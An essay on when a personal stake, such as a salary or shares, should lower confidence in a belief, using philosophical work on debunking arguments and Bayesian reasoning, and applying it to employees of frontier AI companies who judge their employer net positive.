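# Beliefs people are paid to hold: when a stake should lower confidence, and the case of AI company employees

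## What does it mean to say that someone is paid to believe something?

To say that someone is paid to believe something is to say that they gain by holding the view, so the fact that they hold it should carry little weight. The objection is to the person's situation and does not address their arguments. The best-known version comes from Upton Sinclair, the American novelist and socialist who ran for governor of California in 1934 and lost. In *I, Candidate for Governor: And How I Got Licked* (1935), he wrote, "It is difficult to get a man to understand something ..." He had already used the line in his speeches. The quotation researcher O'Toole (2017), in *It is difficult to get a man to understand something*, found it in an instalment of the book that the San Francisco Chronicle printed on 11 December 1934, before the book was published. Sinclair introduces it there with the words "I used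 to say to our audiences".

Sinclair was complaining about newspapers. His programme, End Poverty in California, promised pensions of $50 a month to the old and the disabled, steeper taxes on income and property, and state-run cooperatives for about 700,000 unemployed people. The editors and publishers of California's big papers would not take it seriously, and he thought their pay was the reason.

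The campaign only partly supports Sinclair. Gregory (1994), who wrote the introduction to a reprint of the book, says the major papers kept fairly quiet during the Democratic primary because they suspected that Sinclair would be easier to beat in November than a moderate. Once he had won the primary, they attacked him ferociously. People who time their attacks that way probably understand the candidate well enough. Kyle Palmer, political editor of the Los Angeles Times, told a New York Times reporter that his paper felt no duty "to print both sides" and would beat Sinclair "any way we can", according to a later book review in Palmer's own paper (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Palmer was knowingly partisan, which is a different failing from the one Sinclair's sentence describes. Sinclair had a stake too, since a beaten candidate would rather blame the press than himself. Gregory lists several of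 Sinclair's own blunders, including a careless remark about the unemployed flooding into California if he won.

The thought is older than Sinclair. Quote Investigator's *Long history of a famous quotation* gives an 1893 version by the populist politician William Jennings Bryan, who wrote that it is useless to argue with a man whose opinion rests on "a personal or pecuniary interest" and that one can only outvote him. In a 1922 dialogue by the English author C. E. M. Joad, a character complains that no parson will admit an agnostic's arguments, because the parson's salary depends on not losing the debate. Bryan's advice is drastic, and whether it is good depends on what the paid man has done wrong. The charge that he is paid to believe something doesn't specify that.

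### Four things the charge can mean

Suppose an employee tells a friend that her company does more good than harm, and the friend answers that she is paid to believe it. The friend could mean any of these:

- She is lying. She thinks the company does harm, and says otherwise because candour would cost her the job.
- She believes it sincerely, through motivated reasoning: reasoning that bends, usually without the reasoner noticing, towards a conclusion the reasoner wants.
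- She has never looked at the evidence on the other side. Her work gave her no occasion to, and nobody around her brought it up.
- The company hired her because she already believed it, or she applied for that reason.

A liar's real opinion differs from her stated one and may be well informed, so it is worth asking her for it when her employer can't hear. Palmer, for example, spoke frankly to a fellow journalist. Someone engaged in motivated reasoning has no hidden opinion to recover. She will give the same answer in private as in public, and will be offended by the suggestion that money influenced it.

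Asking her whether she has noticed any influence doesn't help much either. An employee who already held shares in the AI company Anthropic commented on Carlsmith's essay about joining it, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). The employee reported arguing internally for commercially costly measures and never noticing the shares affect the decision. Another reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so failing to notice an influence is poor evidence that it is absent. The employee granted that outsiders should find the risk plausible, but still felt sure that the effect was tiny.

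Someone who has never looked at the other side is, in principle, the easiest to help, because she can be shown the evidence. If she dismisses it with arguments she would never accept on another subject, motivated reasoning becomes the better explanation for her belief. Lack of exposure and motivated reasoning can also be hard to tell apart from the start, because people sometimes avoid a subject when they half suspect what they would find.

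Employers can also hire people who already hold a belief. If an employee held the belief before anyone paid her, the pay did not produce it. Joad's parson presumably believed in God before he took a salary for it. But when a company recruits only people who already approve of it, the approval of a thousand employees adds little evidence beyond the approval of the first few, because people who disagreed would not have applied or the company would have turned them away. The salary can also sustain a belief that came before the job, if it stops the employee from giving the belief up when the facts change.

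Sinclair's word "understand" suggests motivated reasoning. His word "salary" is too narrow, because a person can have a stake in a belief without earning money from it. Here, a stake means anything a person gains or loses depending on what they believe or say, including pay, shares, status, friendships and self-respect.

### The genetic fallacy, and why people ask about interests anyway

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. A parson's salary has no bearing on whether God exists, and water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain whether or not a tobacco company's chemist is the one reporting it.

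Yet courts let lawyers question witnesses about what they stand to gain from a verdict, medical journals make authors declare who funded them, and auditors may not own shares in the companies whose accounts they check. These institutions are not committing the fallacy, because a juror cannot watch the accident, a journal's readers cannot rerun the drug trial, and an investor cannot count the inventory in the warehouse. They have to rely on what someone tells them. How much they should trust it depends on how likely that person would have been to say the same thing if it were false, and a stake in the matter affects that likelihood.

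A person's pay is relevant when she asks a listener to rely on her judgement, since the listener can't see how she reached it, but not when she offers an argument whose every step the listener can check. Most real cases mix the two. An argument may be valid at every step even though its author chose which facts to include, and the listener doesn't know which ones she left out.

Even when a witness's interest in a claim is relevant, it only weakens the support her testimony gave. A listener who learns that she stands to profit should move back towards what they would have thought without her testimony, but has no reason yet to believe the opposite. Philosophers call the careful version of this objection a debunking argument. In public debate, people often make the mistake of concluding that a claim is false because the speaker has an interest in making it.

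### The disputed belief about AI companies

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Calling such a company net positive means that one should expect the world to go better with it than without it, counting all its effects.

That claim is comparative, and weaker than it may sound. Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, thinks the company is net positive in expectation. He also thinks the technology it builds has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. In a wiser and better coordinated world, he writes, nobody would allow any company to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with present knowledge. These opinions are consistent because he is comparing against a world in which other companies keep building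 it.

Other people who worry about the same dangers take the opposite view. According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, seven OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. A company spokesperson told her that Anthropic seeks to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that careful development can succeed commercially, so that companies compete on care. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day in November 2026 when Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters, including a researcher who had resigned from the company two months earlier. Both camps include people who know the field well, so ignorance doesn't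 explain the disagreement.

Two of the three main points of disagreement are the race between companies and safety work. A strong new competitor gives its rivals a reason to hurry, which leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe. On safety work, Carlsmith lists things that a company at the frontier is unusually well placed to do, such as studying the newest models and publishing the results, demonstrating alarming behaviour to the public, setting good norms for the industry and supporting the right regulation. He adds that he is wary of any argument for the company that depends on it doing these things when they would badly hurt its business.

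Whether Anthropic is net good also depends on what would have happened without it. When Carlsmith imagines the present AI landscape without Anthropic, he likes it less. But the people who work there would be working elsewhere, in government, at non-profit organisations or at other AI companies, and the answer depends heavily on where. He counts the company's concentration of safety talent among the reasons the thought experiment might mislead, and says he is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic is net good.

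Nobody can rerun history without an AI company to see whether it made a catastrophe less likely, and the actual outcome may be surprisingly weak evidence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe from AI would be 20% without the company. Its defenders think it lowers the chance to 19%, and its critics think it raises it to 21%. For a risk to everyone alive, a difference of one point either way is enormous. Now suppose decades pass without a catastrophe. The defenders gave that outcome a probability of 81% and the critics gave it 79%, so an onlooker who started out 50% confident in each side should now be about 50.6% confident that the defenders were right.

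Smaller pieces of evidence arrive sooner, such as what a company lobbies for or how openly its leaders speak about danger, but people interpret them in opposite ways. Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, accuses Anthropic of failing to tell governments honestly how grave the situation is. Carlsmith suggests that a company whose warnings carry unusual weight should be careful how it uses its chances to raise the alarm. The same reticence could be commercial caution or a sensible effort to preserve credibility, and an observer cannot easily tell which.

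By contrast, an engineer who predicts that a change in training will make a model better at writing code can run the test. If she was fooling herself, the score will show it, perhaps in front of her colleagues. Someone judging whether the whole company is net positive has no such test. She has to weigh the harm of faster progress against the benefit of better safety research with no agreed scale, and guess how a rival would have behaved in the company's place. She can reach a comfortable answer without believing anything absurd, by giving a little more weight to the research and a little less to the faster progress, and assuming a somewhat worse rival. A reasonable person with no stake could make each of these choices. The consequences for her are also unequal, since concluding that the company does harm may oblige her to leave, while wrongly concluding that it does good affects her no more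 than it affects everybody else.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that even honourable people are prone to rationalise "amidst such ambiguity", and that this is why society prefers that people with substantial power not have extreme conflicts of interest. This seems right, but it shows only that motivated reasoning would be hard to detect here, not that any given employee has engaged in it. A person who badly wanted the answer to be "net negative" would have just as much room to rationalise.

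### Three beliefs that are easy to confuse

An employee who defends her job may be defending any of three beliefs: that the company is net positive, that her own work there is net positive, or that it is permissible for her to work there. Both employees and their critics switch between these beliefs.

Carlsmith separates whether a company is net positive from whether someone should work there. He reasons that, to a first approximation, employees should expect to strengthen whatever their institution is already doing, so working at a harmful company is harmful by default. But a particular job can have the opposite effect. He knows people who work on safety at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be net negative, and he thinks they do good there. A company might also be net positive because of its safety research while employing someone whose only effect is to speed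 up the race. Samin claims that dozens of people work on making Anthropic's models more capable because they think it is net positive for the company to be at the frontier. If that belief is false, they have little else to justify their work.

Whether a job is permissible is a question about duties, and adding up the job's good and bad effects may not answer it. Someone could think her work does good on balance and still hold that nobody may help impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it. Carlsmith believes that no private company should be in a position to impose this risk on every living person, but he thinks it is right for at least some of the people he knows to work at such a company. A person can also think a job is permissible without having an opinion about the company, as many people in ordinary trades do.

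Of the three beliefs, the stake bears most on the belief that the job is permissible, because an employee needs that one to keep working with a clear conscience. If the case for the company starts to look weak, she can fall back on the value of her own work, and if that looks weak too, on the thought that the job is at least not forbidden. Each step may be sound reasoning, and Carlsmith set out the first one openly before starting the job. But someone whose reasoning was biased by her salary could take the same steps in the same order. Confusing the three beliefs also weakens arguments from outside the company. If Adler's acquaintances are right about Anthropic, it does not follow that a given safety researcher there is doing harm, and that researcher's good results would not show that the acquaintances are wrong about the company.

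## When does the cause of a belief give a reason to doubt it?

Every belief has causes, so a belief isn't doubtful just because something caused it. But if an employee had decided by flipping a coin that her company does more good than harm, she should drop the belief once she remembered the coin. The philosopher Kahane (2011) also uses a coin example in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. He thinks a coin flip is a bad basis for belief because it does not track the truth. The coin would have landed the same way whatever the company was doing to the world. He calls such a process "off track" and counts self-interest and vanity among the common examples.

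Kahane writes mostly about evolution and morality, but he thinks that debunking arguments on any subject share one form. It has two premises and a conclusion, and a salary fits into it like this:

- Causal premise: X explains why someone believes p. (Her salary explains why the employee believes that her company is net positive.)
- Epistemic premise: X is off track. (The salary would lead her to that belief whether or not it was true.)
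- Conclusion: the person's belief in p is unjustified. (The employee is not justified in believing that her company is net positive.)

Someone who says "you're paid to believe that" usually takes both premises for granted. Each demands more than it seems to.

### Does the salary explain the belief?

If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics. His limited musical talent would then be part of the reason he believed in relativity, but it casts no doubt on the theory. Kahane uses this example to show that the history of every belief includes factors that don't track the truth. A debunking argument works only if such a factor leaves no role for anything that does track the truth.

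Suppose a salary draws an engineer to an AI company. There she reads internal test results that she could not have seen from outside, and they persuade her that the company's safety research is valuable. She would not hold this belief without the salary, but the salary only explains how she came to see the evidence. Now suppose she reads the same results hoping they will be good, and rechecks only the alarming ones for mistakes. This time the salary has also affected how she judged the evidence. She would probably give the same account of how she made up her mind in either case.

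Learning that the salary came before the reasons doesn't settle whether to doubt the belief. Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease gave Marx the idea, he may then have looked for good reasons, found some, and kept the belief because of them. Kahane calls this post hoc justification, and a belief kept this way is still justified. But in post hoc rationalisation, the original influence, which doesn't track the truth, also shapes the reasons the person comes up with. An employee who joined for the money and studied the case for her company afterwards could have done either.

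An employee's pay would rarely satisfy Kahane's causal premise as he states it, because pay usually contributes to her belief alongside arguments, colleagues and things she has seen at work. The argument can be loosened to allow for this. If pay explains part of her belief, she has less justification than she thought, though perhaps still some, and her confidence should fall accordingly. Worsnip treats justification as a matter of degree in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*.

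Worsnip also explains how an observer could suspect that a stake had influenced a belief. He describes Connor, a billionaire who has become convinced that taxing income is theft. Connor is sincere, and he has fairly sophisticated arguments that he thinks should persuade people who are not billionaires. Worsnip still finds the belief suspicious, because it suits Connor so neatly that his interests quite likely helped to produce it. He admits that nobody could be sure of this from the description alone. This caution is needed because many true beliefs also benefit the people who hold them, as the belief that surgery saves lives benefits surgeons.

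Worsnip calls it wishful thinking when a desire that something be true helps to produce the belief, and motivated reasoning when a desire to believe it does. Connor, for example, might want it to be true that taxing income is unjust, because then he would never have to choose between justice and his fortune. Or he might want to believe it because it is pleasant to think that justice is on his side. Nearly everyone would like it to be true that AI companies make a catastrophe less likely, including most of those who doubt it, since a catastrophe would harm them too, but the companies' employees also have a motive for believing it.

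### Does a salary track the truth?

Money can give people a reason to form accurate beliefs, as when a weather forecaster earns a bonus for accurate forecasts. But an employee of an AI company receives her salary whether the company is making the world safer or more dangerous, so her pay gives her no comparable reason to find out which. Kahane's example of the same pattern is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

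Many other things that shape people's beliefs also have no connection to the truth. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as anything that has influenced the belief but does not bear on whether it is true. She gives the example of Elise, whose birth in San Francisco may have influenced her beliefs about gay rights. A salary and a birthplace both fit this definition, so the employee can fairly ask why anyone should worry more about her pay than about her nationality.

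Avnur and Dion Scott-Kakures argue in *How Irrelevant Influences Bias Belief* (2015) that a desire is a worse influence than an accident of upbringing. Yim offers a reason in *The Puzzle of Motivated Reasoning* (2023). Some influences that have no bearing on whether a belief is true still give a person the concepts she needs to deal with information at all, whereas a desire does not even give her a standard for judging it. An employee needs to have had some upbringing to assess anything, including her company's record, but she could assess that record at least as well if she had never had the salary.

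An upbringing and a stake also differ in how they affect a person's response to new evidence. Someone who grew up in a country where most people distrust nuclear power may start out distrustful and still change her mind when she reads the accident statistics. If she owned a coal mine, she would have a motive to find fault with those statistics and any later ones. A stake keeps pushing a person's judgment in the same direction for as long as she has it, so reading more may not correct the error.

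Still, pay and upbringing can influence beliefs in similar ways. Worsnip describes a philosopher, Jennifer, who grew up in a strongly religious tradition and remains deeply attached to it. She gives secular arguments for moral views that match its teachings, and she also argues that irrelevant influences on a belief don't matter. Her upbringing influences her beliefs through what she wants. A salary can influence beliefs the way a birthplace does, by moving a person to a new city and surrounding her with people who take the company's case for granted. Whether someone wanted a particular answer is therefore more informative than whether the influence on her was financial.

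### Does learning the cause add anything new?

The cause of a belief is sometimes also a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. A salary, however, is not a reason to believe that a company does good or that it doesn't. Even so, White doubts that discovering this kind of cause gives people any new worry beyond the ordinary evidence of error they already have.

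The usual test case is a story the philosopher G. A. Cohen told about himself. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed him because having gone to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

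White thinks that what should trouble Cohen is simply that other able philosophers disagree with him. Vavova describes White's argument, which uses a case where Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that they would reject the distinction if it had any. White accepts that Cohen should still worry. But the worry might come, for example, from knowing that clever professors can make a strong case for a false view, and White argues that it would then be a worry about disagreement again.

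Vavova replies that people can have reason to doubt a belief that nobody disputes. If a dictator had brainwashed a whole population, nobody would dissent, yet a citizen who found out should still distrust what she believed. On her view, disagreement and irrelevant influence are two kinds of evidence of error. This seems right. If everyone who understood frontier AI worked for a company that built it, and they all approved of the companies, no informed person would disagree with them, but their salaries would still be a reason for doubt. In the real dispute, informed people do disagree, so both sides already have some reason for doubt. The salaries add a clue about which side is more likely to be mistaken.

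Vavova's own rule, the Good Independent Reason Principle, is that a person must revise a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about it. "Mistaken" here includes being irrational, overconfident or unreliable. A reason is independent only if it does not rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments and evidence for it.

She illustrates the rule with an imaginary experiment. A woman watches a short video and then reads some data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince her, and she buys her grandmother a puppy. She later learns that half the participants saw a video with subliminal cues that made them read the data in a particular way. The experimenters can't tell her which video she saw. It would be absurd for her to reply that because pet therapy works and she believes it works, she must have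 seen the video without the cues. She has to set aside her opinion of pet therapy when she judges how likely she is to have gone wrong.

The same restriction applies to the employee. She may not argue that her company reduces the risk of catastrophe, that she can see this, and that her salary therefore hasn't harmed her judgement. She may consider how pay affects people's judgement in general, whether she held the view before she had the job, and what people with similar knowledge and no stake think. This evidence can give her reason to keep her belief. Vavova imagines that Cohen learns that the leading philosopher at Harvard was far more charismatic than his counterpart at Oxford. Cohen could then reasonably think that Harvard's students were more likely to have been swayed by charisma, and keep his belief. An employee might likewise point out that her team is paid to find faults in the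 company's models, so she is rewarded for reporting bad news.

Vavova does not offer a formula for how much to revise a belief. Someone may have a strong reason to become slightly less confident, or a weak reason to become much less confident. They also may not know which way an influence has pushed them, though with a salary the direction is usually obvious.

### Would this undermine every belief?

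Nearly all nurses believe that hospitals do more good than harm, and nurses are paid for their work. If a salary were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit this one, along with most of what people believe about their own occupations. Upbringing, friendship and temperament influence nearly everything else people think, so if those influences were also grounds for doubt, it is hard to see which beliefs would be exempt.

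White suspects that debunking arguments depend on a demand that people show, on independent grounds, that their reasoning is reliable before they trust it. Nobody can fully meet that demand, because any attempt to show that one's reasoning is reliable uses that reasoning. He concludes that it must sometimes be legitimate to trust one's own reasoning without independent grounds.

Vavova agrees that the demand is too strong, but says her principle does not make it. The principle requires people to revise a belief only when they have a positive reason to think they have gone wrong, and lacking proof of their own reliability is not such a reason. If a friend remarks that you might be a brain in a vat, you can keep your beliefs. But if the friend confesses to having flipped a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, you have reason to doubt them, because an error that was merely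 possible now has a probability of one half.

The nurse knows she is paid and that pay can bias people. But she can set aside her own opinion and still find overwhelming support for hospitals among patients, statisticians and others who earn nothing from them. Her stake gives her a small reason for doubt, which the independent evidence far outweighs. The employee of an AI company also has a stake, but when she looks for independent support, she finds informed people on both sides.

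Vavova accepts that this reply has a drawback. If all of someone's beliefs rested on one fundamental conviction, he would have nothing left to judge it with once he set it aside, so her principle would never require him to doubt it. This is awkward if a person can make a belief safer from criticism by basing more of his other beliefs on it. It probably makes little difference to beliefs about employers, because most people could set aside their opinion of the company they work for and still have other beliefs to reason with.

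### Can someone with good reasons ignore the cause?

The employee might also reply that her reasons are good. If they are, it hardly matters that she would have held the same belief without those reasons. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested that people whose upbringing inclined them to believe what the evidence supports should "count it as a piece of luck".

Vavova thinks Dworkin's reasoning rules out too many reasons for doubt. Suppose someone learns that a hypnotist made her believe that the capital of Maine is Portland, rather than Augusta. She should start to doubt the belief, even though facts about hypnotists have no bearing on the geography of Maine. By Dworkin's reasoning, she could ignore the discovery because it concerns only how she came to hold the belief. Someone who learns that his favourite biology textbook is badly out of date is in a similar position.

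Kahane distinguishes whether a belief could be justified from whether a particular person's belief is justified. There may be an excellent argument that a company does more good than harm. But if an employee believes this because of her salary, and would have accepted a bad argument just as readily, the excellent argument doesn't justify her belief. Other people can still examine the argument, and a critic who has heard it has to address it.

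But every argument eventually rests on something that isn't itself argued for, and Kahane thinks debunking does the most damage there. If a belief rests only on intuition, discrediting the intuition may leave the belief with no support. The case for an AI company includes judgements that rest almost entirely on intuition, such as how to weigh safety research against faster progress, or whether the company's leaders would behave well under pressure. If an employee's stake has influenced those judgements, neither she nor a listener has much other reason to accept them.

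Because it is so hard to tell whether a company is net positive, the employee could defend her belief by appealing to permissivism, the view of some philosophers that the same evidence can make more than one belief rational. For example, two scientists may reasonably accept different theories because one cares most about simplicity and the other about how much a theory explains. If the question about the company is similar, the employee's and the critic's answers are both rational, and she need not mind that she would have answered differently in another job.

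Vavova points out that even if permissivism is true, a person can violate her own standards. An employee might insist on outside verification before she believes a rival's safety claims, but accept her own company's claims on a colleague's word. Reasonable people can differ over how much verification to require, but she is requiring less from her own company than from its rival. Evidence that she is biased suggests that she may be violating her own standards in this way, so permissivism reduces the worry about her salary but doesn't remove it.

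Worsnip complains that philosophers tend to discuss these questions with examples about graduate school, restaurant bills and imaginary drugs. He thinks arguments for ignoring evidence of one's own irrationality tend to rely on an idealised picture of reasoning, which most distorts cases like Connor's. He has a point, since "my reasons are good, so their origin is irrelevant" sounds much less respectable from a billionaire explaining why he should pay no tax than it does in a seminar on the analytic–synthetic distinction.

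### Why debunking a belief does not show that it is false

When someone discovers that a thermometer is broken, its reading of 30 degrees is no longer a reason to think the room is hot. But the discovery doesn't give them a reason to think the room is cold. Philosophers say that it undercuts the claim that the room is hot, because it removes support for the claim. Evidence that the claim is false, such as frost on the inside of the window, would rebut it.

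Kahane stresses that debunking arguments only undercut a belief, meaning that they weaken the grounds for holding it without showing that it is false. Sometimes one debunking argument applies to a belief and another applies to its denial. If pay explained why employees approve of their company, and a wish for attention explained why its critics condemn it, an onlooker would learn to give little weight to either group's opinion and would know no more about the company than before.

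People mistake undercutting for rebutting partly because of what they believed to begin with. Suppose a man thinks that a company building a dangerous technology probably does harm, but an employee's assurances win him over. When he learns how many shares she owns, he returns to his original view, and the shares feel to him like evidence for it. They have only removed his reason for changing his mind, so he still needs to ask whether the original view was well founded. A listener who started out favourable to the company would stay favourable after learning about the shares.

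A paid advocate can provide evidence against her own side by arguing badly. If a company's best defenders have had years and every incentive to make a good case, and can still produce only weak arguments, that is some evidence that no better arguments exist. The fact that they are paid is not, on its own, evidence against the company.

Undercutting can still considerably weaken the case for a belief. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude is neutral about whether the attitude is justified, except that nobody can then cite its universality as evidence that it is, because everyone would have had it whether or not it was justified. Kahane thinks that Parfit conceded too little, since some beliefs rest only on intuition. But even Parfit's modest version gives a second reason, besides selective hiring, not to be impressed that thousands of thoughtful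 people at AI companies believe in what they are doing. Their agreement is not evidence for the belief to the extent that their pay would have led them to hold it anyway.

### Dismissing someone else as biased

A critic dismissing an employee because of her salary is different from the employee doubting herself because of it. Ballantyne's *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015) examines what people need before they can discount a dissenter in this way. They start from the premise that the dissenter is biased about the matter in dispute, which Ballantyne calls the Bias Premise, and conclude that they have reason to put less confidence in what the dissenter reports. By bias he means a disposition to form inaccurate or unreasonable attitudes, so a biased person may still be right on a given occasion. Ballantyne accepts the inference, but the premise is difficult to establish.

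Some people assume that they are right about a company and use this to argue that someone who disagrees is biased. They reason that the other person is as clever and well informed as they are, so only bias can explain the mistake. Ballantyne rejects this reasoning because it would allow anyone to dismiss everyone who disagrees with them, including people who know far more.

A more defensible version appeals to overwhelming evidence. Members of the Flat Earth Society have seen the photographs taken from space, which leave no room for reasonable doubt, so something must be interfering with how they respond to the evidence. Ballantyne accepts this reasoning and thinks it also works against oil-funded scientists who deny certain claims about human-caused climate change. But he notes that few of the disputes people care about have such decisive evidence. The dispute over whether an AI company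 is net positive certainly does not, so the popular comparison between AI employees and oil-funded scientists is weaker than it looks.

Ballantyne argues that feeling unbiased gives someone very little reason to conclude that the bias must be on the other side, since people generally detect bias more readily in others than in themselves. He compares the feeling to a pilot's sense that her mind is clear at high altitude, where a shortage of oxygen can ruin her judgement without her noticing. Early in the twentieth century, the physiologist J. S. Haldane and his collaborators tested this by sitting in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. Once, onlookers saw that the two men inside were blue and shaking, and let air back in. In their notes from that moment, the men complained indignantly that "some bastard has turned tap". A pilot who suspects that she is short of oxygen needs to check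 an instrument, because rechecking her own sums won't help.

The remaining option is to point to something known to distort judgement. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a high-school music contest, you are convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man in the next seat says the opposite. Then you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can now discount his opinion without assuming that yours is correct. But suppose he is also a professional judge of such contests, trained to avoid favouring his own students. That might cancel the effect of being Aksel's father, and you could no longer simply assume that he was biased.

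A critic who wants to discount an employee's opinion because of her salary needs reason to think that salaries tend to bias judgements of this kind, that her judgement is subject to this influence, and that nothing counteracts it. He may be unaware of anything that counteracts it only because he hasn't looked, and Ballantyne suggests also requiring that he has searched properly. The critic should also check that nothing comparable is distorting his own judgement, because if something is, the same argument discredits his opinion too.

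Ballantyne thinks people seldom meet these conditions. Their theories about what causes bias in others are rough, and in experiments they have sometimes expected more bias in others than there was. They also look for bias selectively. In one experiment he cites, American and Canadian students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interest to him than students who agreed with it. Someone who already thinks an AI company is dangerous will probably notice that its employees own shares before noticing that one of them turned down a better-paid job, or already held the same opinion when they were a student.

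Thomas Kelly's book *Bias* (2022) helps explain why people on opposite sides of a dispute so often accuse each other of bias. Kelly analyses bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. When the standard is the truth, people who disagree about what is true will also disagree about who is departing from it. An employee who thinks her company lowers the risk of catastrophe will see its critics as consistently too gloomy, and they will see her as consistently too hopeful, even if everyone is arguing in good faith. It is therefore important to have evidence of bias that does not depend on the answer to the disputed question. A salary is such evidence, though its strength is limited.

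A listener can sometimes discount testimony without calling anyone biased. Ballantyne mentions a juror who knows that a lawyer will look for experts favourable to her own side. Each expert may be objective, but the juror should still be wary of their agreement. The same caution applies to agreement among employees whom a company chooses to speak to journalists.

Ballantyne concludes that people who cannot dismiss their opponents as biased should often be less confident in their own controversial beliefs. In the dispute about AI companies, this means that critics cannot dismiss everything employees think merely by mentioning their pay, and employees cannot dismiss the critics by calling them envious or ideological. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, adds that in some grey cases, learning what influenced a belief makes a person uneasy but does not justify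 her in giving it up. Yarandi argues that she then has a reason to investigate further. An employee could do this by giving the strongest criticism of her company to a well-informed friend who owns no shares in it, and asking which of her replies the friend finds convincing.

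## How much should a stake lower confidence?

A stake should lower a listener's confidence to the extent that it makes people endorse a claim even when the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 50% is the same as odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is the same as 3 to 1. The rule is:

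odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change confidence in the claim.

A hypothetical listener is 50% confident that an AI company is net positive, and he asks two well-informed people for their verdicts. One has no stake in the answer and would say "net positive" 80% of the time if that were true and 30% if it were false. The other works for the company and would say "net positive" 95% of the time if that were true and 75% if it were false. The table shows how confident the listener should be after each possible verdict.

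| Judge | Verdict | Chance of this verdict if the company is net positive | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | Net positive | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 73% |
| Unpaid | Net negative | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 22% |
| Paid | Net positive | 95% | 75% | 1.27 | 56% |
| Paid | Net negative | 5% | 25% | 0.20 | 17% |

These percentages are invented, and estimating real ones would take experiments and field studies, but they illustrate why the employee's endorsement should count for less. She would probably have given it even if the company did harm. If her pay had made her readier to praise a good company but no readier to praise a bad one, the figures would be 95% and 30%. Her endorsement would then raise the listener's confidence to 76%, slightly higher than the unpaid judge's would.

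How much a stake should lower confidence depends on how often it changes people's verdicts, not on how much money is involved. A modest wage that usually changed people's verdicts would justify a larger discount than a fortune in shares that never did.

If employees would endorse the company equally often whether or not it was net positive, the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral because it changes no one's starting opinion. The listener would stay at 50%, so even completely discrediting the endorsement only removes support for the claim, without providing evidence against it. An endorsement would count against the company only if employees were more likely to give it when the company was doing harm.

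### Testimony against interest

The employee's condemnation lowers the listener's confidence more than the unpaid judge's does, because the employee's praise raises it so little. Before he asks her, he should think there is an 85% chance she will say "net positive". He can't expect her answer to make him more confident on average, because then he should already be more confident. So the 85% chance that his confidence rises by about 6 points has to balance the 15% chance that it falls by about 33.

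The unpaid judge is still the better judge overall. A listener who believed whatever she said would be right 75% of the time, compared with 60% for the employee. But a biased adviser can sometimes be more useful. Suppose a foundation will stop working with the company only if its confidence that the company is net positive falls below 20%. The unpaid judge can't change its decision, because her condemnation lowers that confidence only to 22%. The employee's condemnation lowers it to 17%, which is low enough for the foundation to stop.

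Political scientists have applied this reasoning to governments. A model in Calvert (1985), *The value of biased information*, challenges the conventional view that a good adviser is neutral. Myers (1998), *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the model to foreign policy and argues that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can alert a leader to dangers in a proposal in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. For example, a president should ask why an official who favours nearly every military intervention opposes a particular one.

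An employee's condemnation of her company carries extra weight only if it really goes against her interest. Some employees condemn their company because it passed them over for promotion, or because a rival has offered them a job. Suppose such motives raise the chance that the employee says "net negative" by ten points in either case, to 15% if the company is net positive and 35% if it is not. Her condemnation then lowers the listener's confidence that the company is net positive only to 30%, and he should give it less weight than the unpaid judge's. The same check applies to real resignations, since the person leaving may have gained something as well as given something up.

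### Many speakers with the same bias

One employee's endorsement raised the listener's confidence from 50% to 56%. If he multiplied his odds by the same ratio for each colleague who agreed, ten endorsements would raise his confidence to 91% and twenty to 99%. Any large company could then make him nearly certain of its merit by polling its staff.

The multiplication is valid only if the verdicts are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the company is net positive, one employee's verdict would not help us predict another's. Colleagues' verdicts are rarely independent in this sense, because colleagues hold the same shares, read the same internal documents and have lunch together.

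Suppose instead that there is a 60% chance that employees are so loyal that they all endorse the company regardless of the facts, and a 40% chance that they judge it just as unpaid outsiders would. One endorsement raises the listener's confidence to 56%, and a second raises it to 57%. Each further endorsement should then lower it, to about 52% after ten in a row. Ten people judging independently would seldom all endorse even a net-positive company, so their unanimity is mostly evidence of loyalty. The listener would have more reason to trust the majority if a few people had dissented.

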